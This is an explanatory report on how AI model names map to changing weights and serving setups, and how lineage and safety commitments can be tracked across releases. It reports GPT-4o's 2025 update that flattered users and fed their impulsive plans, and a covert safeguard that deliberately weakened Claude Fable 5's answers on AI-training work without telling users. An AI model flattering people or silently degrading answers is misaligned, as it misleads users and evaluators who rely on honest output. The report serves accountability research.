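# Model lineage disclosure and tracking safety commitments across AI releases

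## What a model name refers to and why it matters

A large language model generates text by running a user's input through a large set of learned numbers, called its weights. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, name them and offer them in apps or through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests. Most users send text to the developer's servers and get text back without ever having a copy of the weights. These developers also publish safety commitments, such as a promise to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. Outsiders who want to check whether a developer has kept its commitments must rely largely on the model's name.

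A model's name is often not enough to identify the model or its origins. A developer can change the system behind a name, offer one model under two names, or release a model without saying which earlier model it came from. Model lineage is how models descend from one another, and lineage disclosure means telling outsiders about that descent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest official account of what happened next. On Thursday 24 April the company began moving users to a retrained version with the same name, and it finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday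 OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI initially thought that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed the changes together had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial had liked it.

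The label stayed "GPT-4o" throughout the episode. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call the update unannounced, which is slightly too strong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted about it the same day (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). Strictly, a silent update is one that the developer does not announce to users at all. Users could learn that something had changed, but not that the model would now flatter them or which version was answering on a given day. OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had too little information.

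Between Friday and Tuesday, the name covered at least three systems: the updated model with its original system prompt, the updated model with the emergency prompt, and the restored older model. During the rollback, two users could presumably get different systems at the same time. Willison (2025) published leaked wording from both prompts. The original told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the replacement told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first thought the original wording had caused the sycophancy, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had ruled this out and called the new prompt a stopgap. Even someone who had read both prompts could not tell whether a change in behavior came from the instructions or the weights.

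Outsiders also disagreed about which version came back. OpenAI said only that it was an earlier one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that staff called the April update HH and the restored version, which dated from late March, GG. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identified the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November. The March date has better support because it comes from reporting inside the company and fits OpenAI's phrase "the previous GPT‑4o version". The difference matters because GG had its own flattery problem (Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates), so a researcher who believed the November model was back would have misread later results.

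It is also unclear whether the April update reached the API. Neowin reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* described the API name chatgpt-4o-latest as pointing to the most recent ChatGPT model. Testing can no longer settle the question, because OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to release a fixed, dated version of the improved model, but by Wu's account it never did.

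### Weights, snapshot, serving configuration, product

"GPT-4o" can mean any of four things, and people who use the name rarely say which.

A model name can refer to a set of weights. Developers save weights many times during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint, whether or not anyone outside the developer uses it. HH and GG were in effect staff names for two checkpoints.

A model name can mean a snapshot, which is a released checkpoint that the developer says will stay fixed under its identifier. The identifier is the text string that a user's software sends to request a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An alias is an identifier that the developer can move from one snapshot to another, as OpenAI did with chatgpt-4o-latest. An endpoint is the identifier together with the web address that receives the request.

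A model name can refer to the serving configuration, which is everything around the weights that can affect an answer: system prompt, safety filters, routing, sampling settings, software and hardware. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers. It also shortened the reasoning time of the "Extended" setting by mistake, and reversed that 25 days later, on 4 February. The release notes mention no change to the weights. Benchmarks of the Extended setting run during that period measured a configuration that OpenAI had not meant to release.

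Finally, a model name can mean the product a customer picks from a menu. One product can draw on several models. Wu reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Two products can also share one model. When OpenAI launched o3-pro, it wrote that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3".

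Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how much behaviour can differ between these meanings of a model name. They had a second model play a user sliding into conspiracy theories or delusion, ran 14 conversations of 20 turns in each setting, and had two research assistants grade every reply for behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. GPT-4o scored 12.70 for negative behaviour through the API and 7.40 in the chat app, although OpenAI's documentation described the two as closely matched. The sample is small, but the gap is more than two and a half times its standard error if one treats the two sets of conversations as independent. The cause is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues suggest it could be system prompts, tools, filters, further training, reduced numerical precision or the routing of sensitive chats to other models.

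### Tasks that need a stable reference

The most basic use of a model name is to attribute an evaluation result, since a finding is useful to others only if they can tell which system produced it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studies how one model acting as evaluator influences AI agents. Eight runs on the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May 2026 gave an average score of 1.176 for the effect under study, but eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero. The researchers checked their protocol and the endpoint and concluded that only a silent update could explain the change. They may be right, but a fault in the software that sends requests or reads replies could also produce exact zeros, and the identifier is not enough to tell which happened.

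Comparing two versions of a model requires a stable reference to each. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with a mid-August run on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Researchers call a measured change under the same model name "drift". The name gpt-5-chat-latest was an alias, so OpenAI could point it to a different version, and the company's release notes for 3 October announce an update to help GPT-5 Instant recognise distress. That update may account for the reversal. If two papers reported these results under the name "GPT-5" alone, a reader would think they contradicted each other.

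The third task is holding developers to their safety commitments. Developers set these out in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for, when they test and which safeguards follow. Each commitment has a trigger, the event that brings it into force, such as a new frontier model or a substantial modification. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. To check whether a commitment was met, people need to be able to tell one model from the next. OpenAI referred users of o3-pro to the o3 system card, saying the underlying model was the same, but outsiders could not verify this. An auditor who tests a model before release also may not know whether the public version is the one they tested. Ristea and Mavroudis add the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Regulators in Europe and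 the United States intervened after reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version fixed the problem.

### Stable references and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define this problem precisely. An identifier is a string that people use to refer to a system. Resolution is the process that maps the string to a configuration. For example, when OpenAI's servers receive "gpt-4o", they select the weights, prompt and filters for that request. The context is the range of times, users and places over which somebody wants to rely on a claim. The identifier has referential stability if it resolves to the same configuration throughout that context.

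In symbols, let *I* be the set of identifiers and *S* the set of configurations that matter for the kind of claim at issue, and let ⊥ stand for "leads to nothing". A resolution is a mapping *r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}. Write *r*(*i*; *c*) for what identifier *i* reaches in circumstance *c*. Then:

stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds when *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*.

A claim about a model name is bound in a given context if the name refers to a model and that reference stays stable within the context. Otherwise, the claim is unbound.

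The condition about ⊥ excludes names like chatgpt-4o-latest, which since February 2026 has resolved to nothing every time, for everyone. Its reference is stable, but it doesn't tie a claim to any model. Stability also depends on the choice of *S*. A new safety filter leaves the reference stable for a claim about only the weights, but not for a claim about how often the app refuses dangerous requests.

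References in ordinary software differ in how reliably they keep pointing to the same thing. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different hash, so a hash can't come to refer to different contents. Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of code, also has tags and branches. A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but it stays fixed only by convention, because its owner can move or delete it. A branch is meant to move as new work is added.

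An alias behaves like a Git branch, which can move to a new version. A dated snapshot is closer to a tag because it stays fixed if the developer keeps its word. However, Ristea and Mavroudis found that the backend metadata OpenAI returned with each answer kept changing even under dated names. Outsiders have no everyday equivalent of a commit hash for hosted models, though a developer could supply one through cryptographic attestation, a signed proof of which configuration produced an answer. People who download open weights can hash the files, but the hash identifies only the weights, and a company that hosts them for others adds its own serving configuration.

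In an invented example, a researcher gives GPT-4o in ChatGPT 200 bad business plans on 26 April 2025, counts 160 replies that praise the plan, and writes that "GPT-4o praises 80 per cent of bad business plans". On 30 April a reader repeats the test and counts 60, or 30 per cent. Here *i* is "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" and *C* is those two days. Because *r*(*i*; 26 April) and *r*(*i*; 30 April) are different configurations, the claim is unbound. It may still be true of the system tested on 26 April, but the reader cannot tell whether the researcher miscounted, graded differently or tested something else. Adding the date would make the claim a better historical record, but the reader still could not rerun the test on the earlier system.

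Binding does not make a claim true, either. A researcher can identify a model by its hash and still grade its answers badly.

### Kinds of lineage

When the configuration behind a name changes, or a new name appears, the next step is to establish how the new system relates to the old one. The term "model lineage" is used for this relationship, but its scope varies. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses it only for fine-tuning. Safety commitments require a broader definition, because a developer can produce a new release in several other ways.

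| Relation | What the developer does | What happens to the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from | Continues training one model on further data | The new model starts from them and alters them |
| Adapter for | Trains a small set of extra weights to run with an existing model | They stay as they were |
| Quantized from | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision | The new model keeps them in rounded form |
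| Merged from | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging | The new model mixes them |
| Distilled from | Trains a model on another model's outputs | The new model need not contain any of them |
| Same weights served differently | Changes the prompt, filters, reasoning time or name | They stay as they were |

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the guide to the largest public library of open models, provides labels for fine-tunes, adapters, quantized versions and merges. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of that library, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. Under this definition, a distilled model is not a derivative, even though it may have learned much of its teacher's behaviour.

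Family terms help describe longer chains of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a tree whose root is a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Every other model has exactly one parent, its ancestors are all the models from that parent back to the root, and models with the same parent are siblings. Merged models don't fit this tree because they have several parents, as *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) notes in sorting models by descent. The definition also assumes that every intermediate model is known, which is rarely safe with a commercial developer that keeps most of its checkpoints private.

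GPT-4o's lineage is hard to determine. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT within a year, each with new post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text. It described post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, which would make the updates siblings. But according to the January 2025 release notes, one update moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, so that version had learned from newer data and may have started from a different base. OpenAI has not said whether HH was a child of GG, a sibling or something more distant.

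## Reading a model identifier

Tracing a release's lineage requires knowing which system its identifier points to and whether the developer can change that. The identifier's format doesn't reliably show this. Anthropic can point claude-sonnet-4-5 to different weights but promises not to do so with claude-sonnet-4-6, and Google has redirected an identifier that contained a date. Each developer's documentation gives its rules, which differ enough that assumptions from one API can be wrong for another.

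### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the IDs of models before the Claude 4.6 generation end in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic's API also accepts claude-sonnet-4-5, an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Starting with the 4.6 generation, full IDs such as claude-sonnet-4-6 and claude-opus-5 have no date, but each still refers to a single snapshot. An updated model gets a new ID, and Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the dateless IDs point to whichever version is newest.

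Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing ID, but this excludes what it calls serving infrastructure. That infrastructure includes the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic, which picks each piece of text from the probabilities the model produces. Changes to it can slightly alter behaviour under the same ID. Anthropic tells users who notice a difference on a previously stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

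"Configuration" in Anthropic's promise therefore covers less than "serving configuration" does in this report, and Anthropic does not list what its term includes. The difference matters less when testing claude-opus-5 on algebra, which mostly measures the weights, than when counting how often it refuses questions about pathogens. Refusal counts may also measure the classifiers, which Anthropic can change without issuing a new ID.

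The same model also has different IDs on other companies' services. Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud. Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, puts "anthropic." in front of the name. For some newer models on Bedrock, customers also add a prefix such as "us." or "global.", because Amazon may process the request in any of several regions. Two papers can therefore print different IDs for the same snapshot, and the ID shows which company's infrastructure handled the requests.

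### OpenAI

OpenAI long offered most models under two names, a dated snapshot and a bare alias. On 13 January 2026, for example, it moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a snapshot dated 2025-12-15. In its API *Changelog*, OpenAI named the new snapshot and told anyone who needed the old one to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. A researcher who had used only the alias could still work out which snapshot it had pointed to before that day and go back to it.

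The aliases that follow ChatGPT are harder to use. Even when an alias includes a version number, OpenAI can change the snapshot behind it, as it did for gpt-5.2-chat-latest on 10 February 2026 and gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 16 March. In May it introduced chat-latest, which has no version number. The changelog entries for chat-latest on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November are worded almost identically. In each, OpenAI recommends another model for production use, invites developers to try chat-latest for chat, and warns that it will regularly update the underlying snapshot. None of the entries includes the name of the old or new snapshot or describes a change in behaviour.

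Small differences in wording matter. Until June, chat-latest pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, the faster kind that answers without long reasoning. From August, OpenAI described it as the latest model available to certain paying subscribers, having changed both the model and the rule for choosing it.

OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT record some updates that the API changelog omits. On 28 May, for example, OpenAI wrote there that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Anyone who measured answer length through chat-latest that month would need that entry. They also could not go back to the earlier version, since the list of snapshots in OpenAI's *Chat Latest* in July contained only chat-latest itself.

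The names of the newest models make it harder to tell a snapshot from an alias. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed only gpt-6-astra, with no dated snapshot. In late November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offered developers four undated names, including gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-luna. OpenAI was still dating some text models in March 2026, when it released gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17.

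OpenAI may have adopted Anthropic's practice of using undated names for fixed models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests this, since it gives gpt-5.6-sol as the "default snapshot" and gpt-5.6 as an alias for it. But OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" for chat-latest, a name it points to a different model every month or two. The lists for chat-latest and GPT-6 Astra even open with the same sentence about locking in a specific version. Without a plain statement like Anthropic's, an outsider cannot tell whether gpt-6-astra will stay on one set of weights.

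OpenAI has already changed what users get under undated GPT-6 names. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later, without changing the names, fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations but did not say whether the weights had changed. When it made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster on 3 February, it did state that the model and its weights were unchanged.

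Some OpenAI identifiers name more than a model. In November OpenAI released gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which combines a model with software designed for clinical questions, including an index of medical sources. A score for that identifier measures the model and software together.

### Google

Google describes four kinds of Gemini identifier. A stable name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, refers to a specific model, and Google wrote in mid-2026 that stable models "usually don't change". A preview name refers to a model that Google may retire with at least two weeks' notice. A "-latest" name is an alias that Google switches to each new release of that type of model, after two weeks' notice by email. Google does not promise stability for experimental names.

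The "-latest" names can switch between preview and stable models. According to Google's API changelog, gemini-flash-latest pointed to a preview in January 2026 and switched to the stable Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google Cloud, however, says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model.

Even a stable Gemini name can be redirected to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated two stable models and began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only 56 days earlier and had used gemini-3.5-flash as an example of a stable name. Software that still requests either name gets an answer from the replacement model instead of an error. The changelog has no earlier warning of the change, though Google may have told customers by email.

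Google had redirected a dated name to a newer model the year before. On 4 April 2025 it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On 6 May it released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and wrote in the changelog that the 03-25 name would point to the new version. Google's announcement, which 9to5Google reproduced, presented this as a convenience, with "no action" required to get the improved model. On 26 June Google redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro, and in November it scheduled both for shutdown on 2 December.

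The identifier gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 pointed to one model in April, a second in late May and a third in July. A claim about that name doesn't refer to a single model if it covers a period that includes one of these switches.

A thread on Google's developer forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), shows how easily people misread the change. The day after the redirection, a developer found that answers were still labelled gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 in the modelVersion field, and concluded that Google had temporarily switched the redirection off. A reply explained that Google had redirected only the paid preview name, while the developer was using the free experimental name, which had the same date. The changelog supports the reply, because it mentions only the preview name on 6 May and records the experimental one as shut down on 26 June. So for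 about seven weeks, two identifiers ending in 03-25 apparently led to different models. The modelVersion field helped to settle the matter, so it is worth saving with each answer, though it is only Google's own label.

### Open weights and other hosts

When a model's weights are open, an outsider can specify an exact version without relying on anyone's promise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is on Hugging Face in a repository named openai/gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face keeps each repository's history in Git. Software that requests the repository by name alone normally gets the newest files on its main branch, so the name works like an alias. The owner can upload new weights or change the template that formats a conversation without changing the name. Adding the full commit hash specifies the exact version of every file in the repository, which a tag does not guarantee.

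Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The host's identifier then stands for both the files and whatever the host has done to them. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a host may quantize or distil a model to make it cheaper to run, and that a malicious host could remove its guardrails or bias or lengthen its answers. The customer sees the same name in each case. Even Google's API lists the company's open model Gemma 4 as gemma-4-31b-it, with no commit hash.

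A host could publish the commit hash and numerical precision of each model it serves. Outsiders could then test that claim by running the same files. Without such a statement, a result from a hosted copy applies to that host's service on that date and may not hold for the original model.

The same problem arises when a second company hosts a closed model, but outsiders then have no files to compare. For instance, customers can buy access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, but they can't tell from a shared model name whether Azure's filters and software match OpenAI's.

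### Retirement dates

A fixed model identifier is useful only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it.

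OpenAI's own table of retirements does not always match those periods. GPT-5 got six months, from notice on 11 June 2026 to shutdown on 11 December. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three, from notice on 14 October to shutdown on 14 January 2027. Neither looks like a specialised variant, and the table gives no reason for the shorter period. The snapshots OpenAI will shut down in January include gpt-4o-2024-08-06, on which researchers got unexplained scores of exactly zero in June 2026. After 14 January, outsiders will no longer be able to investigate that result through OpenAI's standard API.

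Google has also given less notice than its current rule for previews requires. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview 11 days later, on 9 March. That day, Google listed the model as shut down and redirected its name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. For research, a redirect is worse than an ordinary shutdown, because researchers who get an error know that the old model is gone, whereas a redirected request returns a plausible answer that they can mistakenly record alongside the old model's results.

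Providers can also postpone a retirement. A developer wrote in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, another thread on Google's forum, that both models were due for deprecation on 17 June 2026. In September Google said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but only to people who had actively used them before. A researcher new to the API may therefore be unable to replicate an old result on a model that others can still use. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party digest, lists a Google notice of 1 December about further deprecations and automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon.

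Companies that host a model set their own launch and support dates for it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, a document from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a launch date of 8 September and says Amazon will not end support before 8 September 2027. The relevant date is the one for the service that ran the test.

### The system_fingerprint study

Besides what developers say about their identifiers, there is evidence in a short code called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI has returned with its models' answers. OpenAI's documentation described the code as identifying the backend configuration that handled a request, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed. If a dated snapshot always ran on one configuration, identical requests to it should return the same fingerprint.

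Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots) in batches of 100 requests. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and kept the seed and other settings fixed. All requests came from one account in the United States through a stable internet address. They collected 11,600 observations for each name, or 69,600 in total.

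| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

No model name came close to returning a single value. Only the time of the request changed on the researchers' side, so the differences must have come from OpenAI's. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code cannot serve as a stable reference for an evaluation. The numbers support this conclusion, because a researcher who saved one value with a result would usually see a different one on the next request, even if nothing important had changed.

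Ristea and Mavroudis also argue that the results undermine the belief that a dated name leads to one consistent serving configuration. That is right if "configuration" includes every detail of software and hardware, but it does not mean that OpenAI changed the weights. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code represents, and a large service might produce many values by running the same weights on different machines or software builds. The study also cannot show whether behaviour changed, because they counted the codes without comparing the answers that came with them.

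The codes carried some information about which model was answering. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 values, 94 per cent of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name. The match was looser for gpt-4.1, where 67 of the alias's 223 values never appeared under its dated snapshot. Some of those may be rare values that the snapshot's sample missed by chance, but the alias may also have reached machines that the snapshot did not.

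This source of evidence is disappearing. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API. OpenAI also does not let users set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can repeat the study on that model with the same settings. Outsiders have to test the newest models' answers to find unannounced changes.

### Classing an identifier

A reader can sort most identifiers into one of three classes using the documentation alone. "Fixed" here means that the developer promises to keep the same weights, or that a hash guarantees the same files.

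1. Copy the exact string from the request, along with the company that served it, the date and any model name returned with the answer.
2. Look up what the developer says about that kind of name. If it says the name can lead to a newer model, class the identifier as moving.
3. Search the changelog for the exact string. If the developer has redirected it, class it as moving and write down the dates on which it changed.
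4. If the developer clearly promises that the string will keep the same weights, and the changelog has nothing to the contrary, class it as fixed. Note any exceptions, such as safety classifiers.
5. Class everything else as unknown, including names that "usually" stay the same.
6. Write down the retirement date that applies on the service used, and whether requests after that date will fail or go to another model. If no date has appeared, write down the notice period. Check again on the last day of testing.

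Applied to identifiers in early December 2026, the steps give these results:

| Identifier | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Fixed | Anthropic promises one snapshot, but routing, classifiers and sampling logic can change |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Moving | It leads to the newest dated snapshot of that version |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Fixed | OpenAI offers it as a locked version until 14 January 2027 |
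| chat-latest | Moving | OpenAI updates it regularly and offers no way back |
| gpt-6-astra | Unknown | It has no date, and OpenAI has not clearly promised to keep it on the same weights |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Moving | It has led to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026 |
| gemini-4-argon | Unknown | Google says only that stable models usually don't change |
| openai/gpt-oss-120b | Moving | The name alone leads to the newest files |
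| openai/gpt-oss-120b with a full commit hash | Fixed | The hash identifies the exact files, though a host's software may still differ |

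## Establishing which models are related

Even a fixed identifier does not show where a model came from. An outsider can trace this by building a family tree, first from what developers have published and then by comparing the models themselves. Documents come first because they are quick to check and can describe any kind of relation, including distillation and a change of safeguards. Comparing models can expose a false or missing disclosure, but the strongest tests require the weights of both models.

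### Grading the documents

In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) audited the public evidence for 22 parent–child pairs of open models because they needed models known to be related to test a method on. Fifteen pairs got grade A for structured evidence, such as a base_model field in a Hugging Face repository. Six got grade B because the developer had named the parent in prose. The last pair, from the Baichuan2 family, got grade C because its developer had released matching base and chat models without equally clear metadata.

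A similar scale works for commercial models if grade C covers everything an outsider has to infer.

| Grade | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Machine-readable metadata that names the parent | The uploader fills it in and may omit the parent or get it wrong |
| B | An explicit statement by the developer | The developer may make it late, word it vaguely or edit it afterwards |
| C | Inference from names, prices, cutoff dates, tokenizers or architecture | Unrelated models can share all of these |

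Grade A ranks first because it is exact, although a stranger's metadata may deserve less trust than a company's technical report. Metadata is also often missing, so an empty field is not evidence that a model has no parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used hired annotators to record what 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face derived from, among other details that the site's metadata often lacked. Even a filled field may be imprecise. Zeng and colleagues did not record commit hashes when they downloaded their models, so the repositories in their grade A pairs may have changed since.

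Grade C evidence can mislead in both directions. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 2 with ten other models. OpenLLaMA-7B sounds like a descendant, but its developers trained it independently. Vicuna-7B is a descendant, though its name doesn't suggest any link to Llama. Seven of the ten had the same number and size of layers as Llama 2 but shared no ancestry with it.

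Prices are also weak evidence of whether two models are related. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, charged the same for two different models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. It charged six times as much for a faster version of Composer 2.5 that it described as equally intelligent. A shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model, reduces the number of possible relatives, but a developer can reuse a published tokenizer and still train new weights. A later cutoff date may mean a new base model, as it may have for GPT-4o, or just further training on newer text. These clues help outsiders choose which pairs of models to investigate.

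### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5. The relation is therefore "same weights served differently", and the evidence is grade B because the statement is specific but outsiders cannot check it. The two models also had the same price, which fits the statement but would prove little alone.

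Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safety classifiers. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and the development of frontier AI. Partners who defend critical software get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions. In its launch post, Anthropic called the biologists' version "Mythos 5" in one place and Fable 5 with safeguards removed in another. In the system card, it used "Mythos 5" for the model tested without safeguards, so the name can refer to at least three configurations of the same weights.

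When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In June that was Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can turn on automatic fallback, and the response then shows that another model answered. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the safeguards. Because the substitute is the most recent Opus model, it can change while Fable 5 stays the same.

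Scores for Fable 5 in the restricted areas therefore need careful reading. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests, the model made no progress. With fallback, according to the system card, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is part of the same release, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development. The first two results reveal little about the release's weights.

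The effect can also be partial. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the underlying model answers 80 per cent correctly while Opus 4.8 answers 60 per cent. The classifiers flag 40 questions, which are no harder than the rest. In the app, where Opus 4.8 answers the flagged questions, Fable 5 gets 0.8 × 160 + 0.6 × 40 = 152 right, or 76 per cent. On the API, it gets 128 right, or 64 per cent, if the researcher counts blocked requests as wrong.

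Some of the safety evidence for Mythos 5 came from a related model. For expert red-teaming and trials on biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version with its harmlessness safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the released model, but did not compare the two directly.

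The safeguard against frontier AI development was originally hidden from users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on a paragraph in the original 319-page system card. If a user asked for help with work such as building infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately weaken the response. The company wrote that this was "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. Its launch post listed the classifiers' other three areas but not this one.

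Goldman reported that criticism began within hours of the release. Critics felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic reversed the policy and explained why it had adopted it. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives.

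For anyone evaluating the model, the critics had the better argument. The 0.03 per cent was an average over all traffic, and a benchmark on training infrastructure might have fallen almost entirely within the restricted area. A researcher who ran one on launch day could have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's best, with no sign in the output that they had been weakened.

The reversal took about 48 hours. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and it apologised. On 11 June it published a revised system card that listed the safeguard change in a changelog and replaced the original description, keeping only some context on model welfare. The current version therefore lacks the passage that caused the dispute, which is a good reason to save a dated copy of any document used as evidence of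 lineage.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, in March 2026 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Accounts differ on who discovered this, but in each one, people outside Cursor found the connection before the company confirmed it. VentureBeat reported that a developer had found a model identifier in Cursor's API traffic. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credited users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credited Kimi's own employees.

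A model name in API traffic is better evidence than a name usually is, because a company has little reason to mislead itself in its internal labels. It still doesn't show how the models are related. Cursor later settled that question when its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. The Decoder reported that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks, which hosts models for other companies, so the complaint was about disclosure, not unlicensed use.

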